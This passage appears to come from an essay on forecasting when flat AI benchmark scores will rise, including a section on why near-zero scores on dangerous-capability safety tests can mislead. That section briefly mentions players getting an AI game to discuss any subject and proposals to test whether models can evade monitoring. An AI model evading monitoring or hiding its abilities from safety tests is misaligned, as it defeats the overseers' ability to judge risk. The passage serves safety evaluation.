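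Faster progress raises the estimated chance that a plateau will end. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and Epoch attributes that acceleration to reasoning models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November report in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. If plateaus also ended twice as fast, a yearly chance of 33% would become 55%, because one year would contain as much progress as two previously did. But some weak skills may not improve faster even when average progress does.

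Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A successful probe and a successful round of light training may both show that the model already encodes the answer. If the two results were independent and each tripled the odds, they would raise the estimate from 33% to 82%. Because they overlap, they justify a smaller increase.

### Finding the cause

The most useful evidence for such an update comes from finding out why the score is flat. The main causes call for different tests and have different effects on the forecast:

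| Cause | Test | Effect on the forecast if the test is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring hides progress | give partial credit, and compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers | expect a rise, later for tasks with more steps |
| Poor elicitation | try worked examples, written reasoning, tools, more attempts and light training | treat the ability as partly present; it could appear without a new model |
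| Missing training data | look for examples of the skill in the data, add some, and test on new kinds of question | expect a break if developers have a reason to collect the data, and little from more of the usual data |
| Lost input detail | enlarge or crop the image while keeping the model the same, and probe the image encoder | expect gains from zooming tools or a new encoder, and little from a larger language part |
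| Model design | train small models that differ only in design on the same data | expect the failure to last until developers change the design or find a way around it |
| Faulty questions | have people answer the questions that every model gets wrong | correct or remove them; if people disagree too, the achievable maximum is below 100% |

It makes sense to check the questions and the scoring first, because doing so doesn't require training a model. If the answer key is wrong, as it may be for some of the vision-language questions that every model series failed, a forecast of scores on those questions is worthless.

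Sorting the questions before fitting a curve also helps. When Zhao and colleagues tracked individual questions across a model series, average accuracy was between 20% and 90% in about half of the cases. On these questions, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.239 from the lowest quarter of compute to the highest, but it barely rose on questions that models mostly got wrong. A forecaster can expect more scaling to help with the first group, and should look for the cause of the plateau in the second.

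Several causes can apply at once. When a few hundred examples improve a skill, they may be supplying missing data or clarifying what the question means. Testing the model on new kinds of question helps distinguish the two, because an ability it already had should carry over more widely than one just learned from a narrow set of examples. Even the researchers who developed the fine-tuning forecast don't know whether their method brings out existing abilities or speeds up the learning of new ones.

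A diagnosis can also identify one remedy without ruling out others. On Word in Context, for example, a new design might have worked, but it proved unnecessary. If a test finds a particular cause for a plateau and developers are about to remove that cause, forecasters should therefore raise their probability that the plateau will end. The same test result is weaker evidence that the plateau will continue if developers leave the cause in place.

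Whether developers will fix a flat capability depends partly on commercial demand. Counting objects in photographs is useful in many products, so someone is likely to collect the necessary data. Few customers need a model that can name the colour of every block in an artificial object, so developers could leave that weakness in place for years even though 800 examples would fix it.

### One weak skill in a rising average

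A composite index can rise steadily while one flat skill prevents a model from doing a whole job. Suppose a job requires ten skills, each used once, and every step must succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the job is the product of the ten success rates:

| Nine skills | Weak skill | Average of all ten | Whole job completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 81.5% | 1.9% |
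| 99% | 5% | 89.6% | 4.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 98.1% | 82% |

Suppose a job needs ten skills and a model is weak at one of them. Improving the other nine from 90% to 99% raises the average by eight points but hardly changes the chance of completing the job. Repairing the weak skill raises the average about as much and makes the job possible. Someone who watches only the average would see two similar improvements.

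A model taking inventory from photographs, for example, may recognise every product and write an excellent report, but the report is useless if the model miscounts the boxes. To forecast when models will be able to do this work, it is better to list the skills it requires and forecast the weakest one separately than to extrapolate from a general capability index.

The calculation underestimates the chance of success when someone can work around the weak skill. If a person or an ordinary program does the counting perfectly, and the model is 99% reliable at each of the other nine skills, the chance of completing the job is 91%. Companies may therefore start using models well before the plateau ends, but they will save less if people have to stay involved.

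The index is also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a true interval scale, on which an extra point always means the same improvement, just as an extra degree always means the same rise in temperature. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. This is good evidence that models passed harder benchmarks sooner, but it doesn't show that they became useful twice as fast, and it is very weak evidence about any single skill that remains flat.

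### Flat scores on dangerous abilities

AI developers also rely on low scores as evidence of safety. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, some companies specify in advance which capabilities would create unacceptable risks without safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical knowledge make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The companies then test for these capabilities and use the results to decide whether to continue development or release a model.

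A score that stays near zero across several models on a test of a harmful ability can be falsely reassuring, because all the causes of misleading plateaus apply to these tests too. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities may appear abruptly at larger scale, and that even a model's developers may not know about an ability until someone gives the model the right input. They mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found ways to make it discuss any subject.

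Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If a similar change could triple performance on a dangerous task, a test without it would badly understate what the model can do. Safety testers should therefore try hard to get the model to perform the task, using good prompts, tools, many attempts and training on related tasks, before they treat a low score as a limit.

Even a thorough test with no successes leaves some risk. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. This is about 5% when p = 3/n, so a test with 100 failures and no successes can't confidently exclude a success rate of 3%. At that rate, an attacker who could make 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. After 1,000 failures and no successes, the limit falls to 0.3%, but an attacker making 100 attempts at that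 rate would still succeed at least once about 26% of the time. The danger is smaller if the attacker can't tell a success from a failure, or if each attempt is expensive.

Fine-tuning is especially useful when scores stay flat. It's unclear whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or teaches it, but this hardly matters for a model with downloadable weights, because a malicious user could train the model the same way. If light training makes a dangerous task possible, the low score before training offers little protection. The forecasting method based on fine-tuning could also give developers some warning about their next model, although its results so far don't cover complex tasks that combine many skills.

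A limit on pretraining loss would not guarantee that a dangerous ability stays flat. Ivanov found that open models kept improving at the same loss, and Radar Digital reports that Kaplan warned such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic instead proposes testing what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to developing new systems.

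The right policy also depends on how much harm a wrong forecast could do. If a precaution would prevent the harm from a break in the plateau, it is worth taking when the probability of a break is greater than the burden of the precaution divided by the size of the harm. If the harm is 100 times as large as the burden, a probability above 1% is enough. A forecaster can therefore expect a dangerous ability to stay flat for another year, at odds of two to one or better, and still advise a developer to prepare for a break.
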